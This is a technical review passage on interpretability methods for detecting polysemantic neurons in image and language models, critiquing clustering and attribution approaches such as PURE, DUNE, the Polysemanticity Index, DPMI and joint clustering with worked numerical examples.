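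Such a rule is hard to set because points can score well without forming separate groups. If we spread points evenly along a line and cut the line in the middle, the average silhouette is about 0.62, which is higher than for the three real groups in the table. A neuron for seashores could produce a similarly high score if its images ranged smoothly from close-ups to distant views. The score is therefore informative only when compared with the score for images that don't form groups.

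### Clustering by density

HDBSCAN, which Bağcı and colleagues use in DUNE instead of k-means, looks for regions where points are densely packed. It works roughly as follows:

1. For each point, find the distance to, say, its fifth-nearest neighbour. This is small in dense regions and large for isolated points.
2. Define the separation of two points as the largest of three numbers: the distance between them and the neighbour distance of each. This moves isolated points further from everything else.
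3. Start with all the points in one group, linked through neighbouring points, and gradually lower the largest separation that a link may have, so that the group breaks apart.
4. Count a break as a split only if both parts have at least a minimum number of points. If one part is smaller, treat its points as having dropped out.
5. Keep the groups that survive over the widest range of densities, and leave all other points unclustered.

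The clustering method determines the number of clusters from the data and gives each point a probability of belonging to its cluster. The picture of a dog inside a maze, which was equally far from both of PURE's centroids, would probably not be assigned to any cluster.

The user still sets HDBSCAN's minimum cluster size. With a minimum of five, it would miss a meaning that appears in only four of a neuron's top images. Standard implementations also don't return a single cluster unless the user allows it, so a neuron with one meaning may end up with several clusters or none. Density is also hard to estimate from 100 points with hundreds or thousands of entries each, because the distances between them tend to be similar.

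### SPICE, and convolutional networks compared with transformers

Some recent work still fixes the number of clusters in advance. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025), which describes neurons in language models, collects 1,000 pieces of text that strongly activate each neuron and always sorts them into five clusters.

In *SPICE*, Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026) object to this practice and choose the number of clusters separately for each neuron. Their method also avoids propagation rules that apply to only one type of network, so they can use it on both convolutional networks and transformers, which divide a picture into patches and repeatedly exchange information between them. They describe their study as the first systematic comparison of polysemanticity across the two types. The abstract doesn't include the rule for choosing the number of clusters, any numerical results, or which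 type was more polysemantic.

In *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, Kim, Kim and colleagues describe transformers as more polysemantic, but they rely on earlier work for this and study only transformers. Whether transformers are more polysemantic probably depends on which of their units count as neurons. Some units come straight after a nonlinear function, like those in a ResNet. Others are entries of the vector that passes from layer to layer, which are less likely to line up with features and so may look more polysemantic.

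### The Polysemanticity Index

Gupta and Kumar build the silhouette into their Polysemanticity Index. For each channel in the last two blocks of ResNet-50, they take the 50 most activating patches from Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes, and embed them with CLIP. They then compute three factors:

- Separation is the highest average silhouette that k-means reaches with two to five clusters.
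- Class agreement is the normalised mutual information between clusters and class labels, which is 1 if they match exactly and 0 if they are unrelated.
- Nameability comes from comparing each cluster's average embedding with 1,602 phrases. It is the similarity to the best phrase minus the similarity to the second best, averaged over the clusters.

To calibrate each factor, they recompute it on 20 randomised versions of the data, subtract the mean of those 20 values from the real one, and divide by their standard deviation. A sigmoid then maps the result to between 0 and 1, so that a factor at chance level scores 0.5. The index is the product of the three calibrated factors, so a neuron at chance on all of them scores 0.125.

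Gupta and Kumar's randomisation for class agreement is sensible, because shuffling the cluster assignments breaks any link with the class labels. The rotation they use for separation can't work, because it leaves the silhouette unchanged. In the dog and maze example, the silhouette is (√26 − √2)/√26, or about 0.72, both before and after any rotation. Every neuron should therefore score about 0.5 for separation.

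Gupta and Kumar report a very different result, measured by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen real neuron scores higher than a randomly chosen randomised one. For separation alone, the AUROC in the last block is 1.000, or perfect discrimination. They attribute this to rotation destroying the geometric structure, although they also note that rotation preserves distances. The procedure they describe can't produce that result, so the published code may do something else. A workable alternative would be to draw random points from a single smooth cloud with the same overall spread as the real embeddings, and compute the silhouette of the random points.

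The AUROC of the full index in the last block is 0.987 in the paper's table but 0.599 in its text. The lower figure is probably a mistake, since the paper gives about 0.99 elsewhere. The higher value would mean that nearly all the channels score above the randomised data, including channels with one meaning, so it wouldn't show that the index detects polysemantic neurons. Testing whether the index distinguishes polysemantic from monosemantic neurons would require a set of neurons that people had already sorted.

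Nameability has a different weakness, since its formula never compares the clusters with each other. If both of a neuron's clusters match "dog face" far better than any other phrase, the neuron scores as highly as one with a cluster for dogs and a cluster for cars. Nameability also depends heavily on the model that embeds the phrases. When Gupta and Kumar recomputed it for 200 neurons with another CLIP text encoder, the rank correlation between the two sets of scores was about 0.21.

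The overall rankings are unstable too. Using 40 patches per neuron instead of 50 gives a ranking whose correlation with the original is only about 0.42, even though the 40 strongest patches are all among the 50. This low rank correlation is hard to reconcile with Gupta and Kumar's description of the rankings as robust to reasonable changes in settings.

These problems also weaken the finding about depth. The median score in the last block is above the 75th percentile of the block before it. The highest-scoring channels respond to things like fur, stripes and latticework in the earlier block, and to dog faces, car wheels and bird wings in the last. CLIP can probably name the second group more easily, so nameability, like class agreement, would rise with depth even if the neurons had no more meanings.

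### Swapping patches

Gupta and Kumar also tested whether the clusters contain what activates the neuron. For 10 high-scoring neurons in the last block, they took pictures, replaced the patch that activated the neuron most, and measured the change in activation:

| Change to the picture | Effect on the neuron at the original position |
|---|---|
| Patch from the same cluster | Rises by 0.15 on average, relative to its typical range |
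| Patch from the neuron's other cluster | Falls |
| Patch from an unrelated neuron | Falls |
| Patch from the same cluster, placed elsewhere | Hardly changes |

A fifth condition, changing some other region of the picture, didn't produce the increase either.

They read this as strong causal evidence for the clusters, but the fall in the second row is surprising. Both clusters come from the neuron's 50 most activating patches, so if the neuron responds to both dogs and mazes, pasting a maze over a dog should keep it active. The surroundings may explain the fall, because a neuron this late in the network responds to most of the image, and a patch of maze in a garden is unusual. In that case, the test partly measures how well a patch fits its surroundings. Pasting patches from both clusters onto the same plain background would be more informative, since both should activate a polysemantic neuron.

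The last row adds little because Gupta and Kumar measured the activation at the original position after changing a different position. They conclude that the neuron is sensitive to where the feature appears, but a convolutional network applies the same weights at every position, so the channel may well have responded at the new one.

### A graded score from a mixture model

A neuron with 95 dogs and 5 mazes among its top images is arguably less polysemantic than one with 50 of each, although both have two clusters. Some measures therefore give a degree of polysemanticity instead of a count. *CoE* (2025), for example, uses an entropy. With the standard entropy formula, the even split would score 1 bit and the uneven one about 0.29 bits.

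Two years after PURE, Gupta and Kumar's *DPMI* proposed an index based on a Dirichlet process mixture. A mixture model treats the data as coming from several overlapping bell-shaped clouds. The Dirichlet process lets the number of clouds vary, because each point can start a new one. Once n points have been assigned, the next point joins a cloud of m points with prior probability m/(n + α) and starts a new cloud with prior probability α/(n + α). The model combines these probabilities with how well each cloud fits the data, so the result can be one cloud or many.

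Choosing α still means assuming roughly how many clouds there are. With α = 1 and 100 points, the prior alone gives about five clouds on average, and a larger α gives more. Gupta and Kumar reduce the effect of unnecessary clouds by weighting the count by the Jensen–Shannon divergence. This measures how much two distributions differ and is zero if they are identical, so two clouds that largely overlap add little to the score.

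On artificial data, the index had a rank correlation of 0.755 with the true degree of polysemanticity and did better than seven other measures. The correlation was only 0.255 in a harder test on a small transformer trained on modular arithmetic, where Fourier analysis gives an independent measure of what each neuron encodes. The p-value was below 10⁻⁸, so this correlation is very unlikely to be zero, but it is weak.

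Gupta and Kumar also compared six architectures and found that neurons in language models scored 0.8 standard deviations higher than neurons in vision models. If both sets of scores were bell-shaped with equal spread, a random language neuron would score higher than a random vision neuron about 71% of the time. They call the difference a "robust cross-modal law", which is too strong a claim for six architectures. The language and vision models may also differ in size and design. Text divides into discrete words while photographs vary smoothly, which could affect the number of clouds found. The weak correlation on the arithmetic transformer is another reason to treat the comparison as provisional.

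### How common polysemantic neurons are

Estimates for image classifiers range from a small minority of neurons to most of them:

| Source | Neurons | Criterion | Polysemantic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dreyer and colleagues | All 2,048 in the second-to-last layer of ResNet-50 | Splitting the crops in two improves CLIP distances much more than usual | A few hundred |
| Dreyer and colleagues | Five picked at random from the same layer | The researchers' own judgement | Three |
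| O'Mahony and colleagues | Those examined in a late layer of Inception V3 | "Some amount of polysemanticity" | A majority |

The networks differ, but the criteria probably account for much of the gap between the two counts. O'Mahony and colleagues use a threshold low enough to treat facets such as scuba divers and coral as separate meanings, and they cluster activity from whole photographs, including the backgrounds. Both choices raise the count. Dreyer and colleagues count only neurons that stand out from the rest, and their crops exclude much of the background. Their criterion can also miss neurons with three meanings, such as neuron 1177, so their count of a few hundred may be too low even if only clearly unrelated meanings are included.

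Three out of five gives a 95% confidence interval of about 15% to 95% for the share in the whole layer.

Comparisons between networks are also uncertain. Splitting the crops improves CLIP distances less in ResNet-34 than in ResNet-101, which Dreyer and colleagues take as a possible sign that ResNet-34 is less polysemantic. A simple version of superposition would predict that it is more polysemantic, because it has only 512 neurons in that layer, a quarter as many as ResNet-101, to distinguish the same 1,000 classes. ResNet-34 may represent fewer features, or its neurons may have more meanings each, which a split into two clusters would partly hide.

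For a better estimate, people would judge the crops of randomly sampled neurons without seeing any clusters. They would need instructions on whether divers and coral, for example, count as one meaning or two. With 200 neurons, an estimate of 20% would have a margin of error of about 5.5 percentage points. Researchers could also use the same judgements to find the silhouette score or merging height that best matches what people count as separate meanings.

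## What attribution can and cannot show about a neuron's meanings

Even with the right number of clusters, PURE can only separate meanings that reach the neuron through different upstream channels. Dreyer and colleagues assume that each meaning has its own circuit. The assumption fails if two meanings share the same channels, or if one meaning arrives through different channels on different images.

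### Shared channels and split concepts

Suppose a neuron has two upstream channels, each with a weight of 1. The first channel is itself polysemantic and responds to both dogs and mazes, while the second responds to neither. If a dog image and a maze image each produce an activation of 5 in the first channel, both have the attribution vector (5, 0). No clustering algorithm can tell them apart, so the neuron looks monosemantic.

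In real networks the overlap is probably partial. Hesse and colleagues compared the average attribution vectors for digital clocks and cauliflowers in ResNet-50 and found a cosine similarity of 0.47, so even unrelated classes can share a good deal upstream. Partial overlap leaves some difference that clustering can use, but other differences between the images can outweigh it.

Now suppose the neuron has only one meaning, dog heads. One upstream channel responds to heads facing left and the other to heads facing right, so the attribution vectors are (5, 0) and (0, 5). K-means puts the left-facing and right-facing heads in separate clusters, and the average silhouette is 1, compared with 0.72 for the dogs and mazes in the earlier example. The silhouette can therefore be high even when k-means has split a single concept into two clusters.

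The dog-head circuit that Olah and colleagues traced in InceptionV1 in 2020 works much like this. A neuron where the circuit's two pathways join would have two clusters of attributions. A neuron one layer later that received only the combined signal would have one cluster, even though both neurons detect dog heads. This is one circuit in an old network, so it shows that the problem occurs but not how often.

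In another example, *Pruning for Feature-Preserving Circuits in CNNs* (2022) divides a circle detector into smaller circuits for simpler parts. Most people would call a circle one concept, even if the network assembles it from separate arcs.

### When one class dominates the top images

PURE fails on neurons 614 (lacewings) and 1055 (buckeyes) for a different reason. The dominant class forms one cluster, and everything else falls into the other.

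A made-up neuron shows why k-means does this. It responds to veined patterns and to fences, and its top images are 50 lacewings, 25 leaves and 25 fences. Lacewings and leaves both count as veined patterns. The attribution vectors form three tight groups. The centres for lacewings and leaves are 5 apart, those for leaves and fences 5.5, and those for lacewings and fences 7. Ignoring the small spread within each group, the total squared distances are:

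| Clusters | 50 lacewings, 25 leaves, 25 fences | 33 of each |
|---|---|---|
| Lacewings and leaves; fences | 417 | 413 |
| Lacewings; leaves and fences | 378 | 499 |

When the groups are the same size, k-means separates the two meanings. With 50 lacewings, it puts the leaves with the fences, even though the leaves are closer to the lacewings. This is because moving the cluster centre away from 50 lacewings would add more to the total squared distance than grouping the leaves with the fences does.

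The attributions may be accurate here, since photographs of lacewings probably activate the neuron through much the same channels. A different clustering algorithm might not help. HDBSCAN finds dense regions, and the lacewings form the densest one. Dreyer and colleagues report that clustering by activations also goes wrong on the same two neurons. A simple fix to try is limiting each class to, say, five of the top images. This requires class labels, and it would leave a neuron that responds to only one class with mostly weaker examples.

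### One layer back or several

Dreyer and colleagues go back one layer for simplicity and list clustering on full circuits as future work. Going further back could solve the problem of the channel that responds to both dogs and mazes. If its activation comes from fur and snouts for a dog and from walls and corners for a maze, the vectors two layers back might be (3, 2, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 3, 2). These are about 5.1 apart, while the vectors one layer back are identical.

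But the extra depth makes the dog-head problem worse. A neuron that receives only the combined signal has one cluster at a depth of one layer, but two once the attributions reach the left-facing and right-facing detectors. In much earlier layers, the channels represent edges and colours, so the clusters would mostly reflect how the images look. The best depth may therefore differ from neuron to neuron, and choosing it requires some idea of the neuron's meanings.

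### The attribution rule and negative contributions

The attribution rule matters less one layer back than over a longer path, because a neuron's pre-activation is a sum. Bağcı and colleagues call weight times activation the exact contribution. But because of ReLU, it doesn't always equal the effect of removing a channel on the neuron's output.

Suppose two channels contribute 8 and −5, and the bias is zero, so the neuron's activation is 3:

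| Channel | Attribution | Fall in activation if we remove it | The same, with negative values set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 8 | 3 | 3 |
| Second | −5 | −5 | 0 |

Removing the first channel would take the total to −5, but the activation can't go below zero. Removing the second would raise the activation from 3 to 8. The three columns would give k-means quite different vectors for the same image.

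Setting negative values to zero can also erase a real difference between meanings. If one kind of image gives the attributions (8, −3) and another gives (5, 0), replacing the −3 with zero and scaling both vectors to length 1 makes them identical. Inhibition may well matter to a neuron's meaning, as in the dog-head circuit, where the left and right pathways inhibit each other. But negative contributions may also come from something irrelevant in the background, and keeping them, as PURE does, then adds noise.

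### Positions and weaker activations

An attribution vector with one number per channel can mix two meanings that appear in different parts of a picture. If a dog on the left gives (5, 0) and a maze on the right gives (0, 5), summing over the whole picture gives (5, 5), which is equally far from both. Bağcı and colleagues avoid this by computing a separate vector for each position, or for each image patch in a transformer. But neighbouring positions on one dog give nearly identical vectors, so a single photograph could produce a dense group of its own, much as the lacewings do.

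The choice of images also limits the result. PURE uses the 100 images that activate a neuron most strongly, so it can miss a meaning that activates the neuron less strongly. For DINOv2, Bağcı and colleagues instead clustered each neuron's 400,000 strongest activations from roughly 2.6 million sampled patches.

Scaling matters more when activations cover a wider range. A strong dog image at (10, 0) and a weak dog image at (4, 0) are 6 apart, but the weak dog image is only about 5.7 from a weak maze image at (0, 4). Without scaling, k-means could therefore group the images by strength. Scaling the vectors to length 1 makes the two dog vectors identical.

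Bağcı and colleagues also tested whether one concept can predict a unit's activation on all kinds of images, including those that activate it weakly. The average correlation between predicted and actual activation was 0.10 for DINOv2's original neurons and 0.34 after DUNE split them. That is a clear improvement, but a correlation of 0.34 accounts for only about 12% of the variance. Some of the shortfall may come from the separate model that estimates how strongly each concept is present. Even so, a label that fits a unit's top images well may describe little of what the unit does on other images.

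### What the ablations cover

An ablation changes one part of a method to see how much that part matters. Dreyer and colleagues suggest ablations for the depth of the circuit, the attribution rule and the clustering algorithm, but report results only for different numbers of clusters and different ResNets.

Bağcı and colleagues found on DINOv2 that dividing each neuron's weights at random gave much worse results than dividing them by attribution clusters, so the gain doesn't come merely from having more units. Clustering with HDBSCAN did better than clustering with k-means on the coherence of the top images and in the ranking by vision-language models, but slightly worse at predicting activations from a concept.

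Bağcı and colleagues also tried clustering activations instead of attributions. This gave more coherent top images by one measure but did worse on the other two. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of this change because, as they point out, the activation versions also built their units differently. None of these ablations varies the attribution rule or the number of layers, so it's unclear how much those choices matter.

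### Concepts spread over several neurons

A method that starts from one neuron's top images can miss a concept that the layer represents well. In the earlier example of superposition, a dog gives two neurons the activations (1, 0), a maze gives (0, 1) and a car gives (0.7, 0.7). If dogs and mazes are common in the dataset, dogs fill the first neuron's top images and mazes fill the second's, so cars appear in neither set. Both neurons then look monosemantic, and PURE has no car images to cluster.

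If cars reach both lists, PURE would find a car cluster in each neuron, but nothing would indicate that the two clusters belong together. Bağcı and colleagues acknowledge that DUNE has the same problem. It treats each neuron separately, so units from different neurons may encode the same concept. They suggest removing units whose activations are strongly correlated, but the network would then no longer compute exactly the same outputs. Sparse autoencoders avoid this duplication across neurons by decomposing the whole layer at once.

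### Attention in transformers

A convolutional layer uses the same weights for every image, but attention, the step in which a transformer's patches exchange information, computes new weights for each image. Each patch then receives a sum of information from all the patches, weighted by these values.

Suppose the patch on a dog's forehead gives the patch on its ear an attention weight of 0.8, and the ear patch supplies a value of 5, so the contribution is 0.8 × 5 = 4. An attribution rule that treats the 0.8 as fixed credits the ear patch with the 4, but gives no credit to whatever made the forehead patch attend to the ear. Two images could therefore have the same contributions even though their attention weights arose in different ways. If the rule also traces how the weights were computed, the sum is no longer linear, and different rules can give different attributions. The weights also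 always add up to 1, so more attention to the ear means less for everything else.

Bağcı and colleagues apply DUNE to linear layers and to convolutions that process one position at a time, and leave attention heads to future work. In DINOv2, they compute contributions at the layer that produces the output within a single patch, after attention has already moved information between patches. These contributions can show which of that layer's inputs activated a unit, but not which other patches the information came from.

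### Removing a cluster's channels

One way to check a cluster is to cut the neuron's connections to the channels it depends on. If the dog cluster depends on channels for fur and snouts, cutting those connections should stop the neuron's response to dogs and leave its response to mazes intact. Cutting only these connections is better than switching off the channels altogether, since the channels also feed other neurons.

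The test means little on the images that produced the clusters. If fur and snouts contribute 5 to the neuron's pre-activation on a dog, removing them must lower it by 5, because that is how we computed the attribution. The test is more informative on new photographs, especially if people labelled them without seeing the clusters and some of them activate the neuron only moderately. The patch-swap test by Gupta and Kumar is a related check, but it changes the picture instead of the connections.

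The test can confirm that two groups of images use different channels, but people still have to judge whether the groups count as different concepts and so whether the neuron has two meanings. In the dog-head example, removing the left-facing channel abolishes the response to left-facing heads and leaves the response to right-facing heads unchanged, even though both groups show dog heads.

*Pruning for Feature-Preserving Circuits in CNNs* takes a similar approach but covers all the layers below the neuron. Its example is a channel in AlexNet's last convolutional layer that responds to terriers and metal cylinders. For each of these two groups of images, the procedure separately prunes kernels, the small grids of weights that connect one channel to another. It tries 70 levels of pruning, keeping between 50% and 0.5% of the relevant kernels, and selects the smallest circuit that still roughly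 reproduces the channel's activations. It then compares the two circuits.

The two circuits should contain largely different kernels if the channel has two separate mechanisms, and mostly the same kernels if it detects something that terriers and cylinders share. Comparing the circuits tests PURE's assumption more directly than measuring agreement with CLIP, and it could detect separate routes that only diverge several layers back.

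### Tracing circuits from a single image

Kwon, Lee and Choi (2025), in *Granular Concept Circuits*, trace circuits forwards through the network instead of backwards from a neuron. They start with one image and proceed as follows:

1. Pick the neurons whose activation on this image is in the top 1% across all images.
2. Set one of these neurons to zero and measure how much each neuron in the next layer falls. Count any rise as zero.
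3. Keep a connection if the fall is unusually large and the two neurons share more of their top images than average.
4. Repeat from the newly added neurons until there are no more connections to follow.

Each starting neuron gives one circuit. For a photograph of a scoreboard, the method found 17 circuits in ResNet-50, including ones for the sky, flags and a clock.

Starting from one image helps with polysemantic neurons, because the same neuron can lead to different circuits for an image of a dog and an image of a maze. But the circuits still consist of whole neurons. The rule about shared top images also disadvantages polysemantic neurons. If half of a neuron's top images are dogs and half are mazes, it can share at most half of them with a neuron that responds only to dogs.

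Kwon and colleagues tested the circuits by removing the neurons in them and measuring the logit, the score the network gives a class before turning scores into probabilities. Across 100 random images, the average logit in ResNet-50 fell from 17.2 to 6.4. Removing the same number of random neurons lowered it to 15.7, and removing neurons from outside the circuits lowered it to 16.1.

The circuits clearly contain neurons that matter for the prediction, but this is partly because every circuit starts from a neuron that is unusually active on the image. Removing such neurons would probably damage the prediction a lot even if the method had grouped them arbitrarily. A fairer test would compare this with the effect of removing equally active neurons outside the circuits. To show that each circuit carries one concept, researchers would have to remove one circuit at a time and check that the others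 still work.

One of their examples comes closer to this. ResNet-50 had misclassified an image of a schipperke, a small black dog, as a soccer ball. Silencing a circuit linked to soccer balls raised the score for the correct class, and so did amplifying a circuit linked to schipperkes.

Kwon and colleagues also removed individual connections in the last block of ResNet-50, starting with the strongest. Performance fell slightly more steeply when connections were ranked by an earlier method that uses activation times gradient, the same product PURE uses, but the overall drop was larger with Kwon and colleagues' own circuits. This is some evidence that the product identifies influential connections in a ResNet. However, the earlier method ranks connections by their effect on the network's final decision, so the result doesn't carry over directly to the attributions of a single neuron.

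Kwon and colleagues acknowledge that one concept may be spread over several circuits, especially when the threshold for keeping a connection is strict. The dog-head problem can therefore occur here too.

### Clustering by meaning and mechanism together

In *Shared Semantics, Divergent Mechanisms*, Cho, Roh and Kim (2026) combine semantic embeddings and attributions in one clustering, but they cluster a language model's possible answers to a question instead of a neuron's top images. They found some answers with similar meanings but different attributions, much like the two dog heads, and others with different meanings but similar attributions, much like the dog and the maze.

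Their method looks for the clusters with the lowest cost

H + βₑDₑ + βₐDₐ

where H is the entropy of the cluster sizes, which rises as the items are spread over more clusters. Dₑ is the average squared distance from each embedding to the centre of its cluster. Dₐ is the average distance for the attribution vectors, measured by adding up the absolute differences between their entries. The user chooses the weights βₑ and βₐ, and the method splits a cluster when the distances fall by enough to pay for the higher entropy.

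We can apply this to the two problem neurons. Suppose the embeddings have length 1, with a cosine similarity of 0.2 between dogs and mazes, and the two kinds of dog head have the same embedding. As in Cho and colleagues, we scale each attribution vector so that the mean of its squared entries is 1. With βₑ = 2 and βₐ = 0.4, the costs for equal numbers of each kind of image are:

| Images | One cluster | Two clusters |
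|---|---|---|
| Dogs and mazes through one shared channel | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| Left-facing and right-facing dog heads | 0.57 | 0.69 |

The method correctly separates dogs from mazes and keeps the dog heads together. If we swap the two weights, the costs of one cluster become 0.16 and 2.83, and the method makes both mistakes again. Combining the two kinds of evidence can therefore solve both problems, but only with suitable weights.

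For their main experiments, Cho and colleagues took 300 ambiguous questions and sampled 500 answers to each from Qwen3-8B, a language model. They computed attributions for the features of transcoders, networks trained to imitate a layer using units that are rarely active. For a question about who sang a particular song, the coarsest clusters reflected the style of the answer, such as whether the song title was in bold, while the artist named varied within each cluster. Attribution clusters for images might also reflect pose or background.

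Joint clustering reportedly gave the lowest combined distance in 94% of settings, compared with k-means on embeddings or attributions alone. This is weak evidence, because the joint method minimises that distance. The attribution distances also look inconsistent. In one setting, the joint method puts nearly everything in one cluster and has an average attribution distance of 18.85, while k-means on attributions uses more clusters and has an average of 45.08. Splitting a cluster can't increase this distance if each part has its own best centre, so the two figures probably use different centres or scales.

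Their steering experiment is more informative. For each cluster, they picked a typical answer, took the 5 or 10 features with the largest attributions, and made these features stronger or weaker. They then measured whether the model's preference for the answers in that cluster changed accordingly:

| Source of the features | Rank correlation between steering strength and preference |
|---|---|
| Typical answer from a joint cluster | 0.20 to 0.35 |
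| Random answer from a joint cluster | 0.10 to 0.22 |
| Typical answer from an embedding-only cluster | −0.13 to 0.05 |

Grouping answers by meaning alone gave almost no control over the model, while the joint clusters gave some. But the experiment doesn't include clusters based on attributions alone, which PURE uses, so it doesn't show whether adding the embeddings improved anything. Cho and colleagues also caution that their attributions are linear approximations, and that successful steering doesn't prove they found the only features responsible.

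To adapt the method to image classifiers, researchers could combine PURE's attribution vectors with CLIP embeddings of the cropped top images. They would then need something other than CLIP to evaluate the clusters. CLIP's bias toward objects would also affect the clustering, so a large βₑ could split neuron 271 into dog ears and toy windmills even if the neuron detects triangles.
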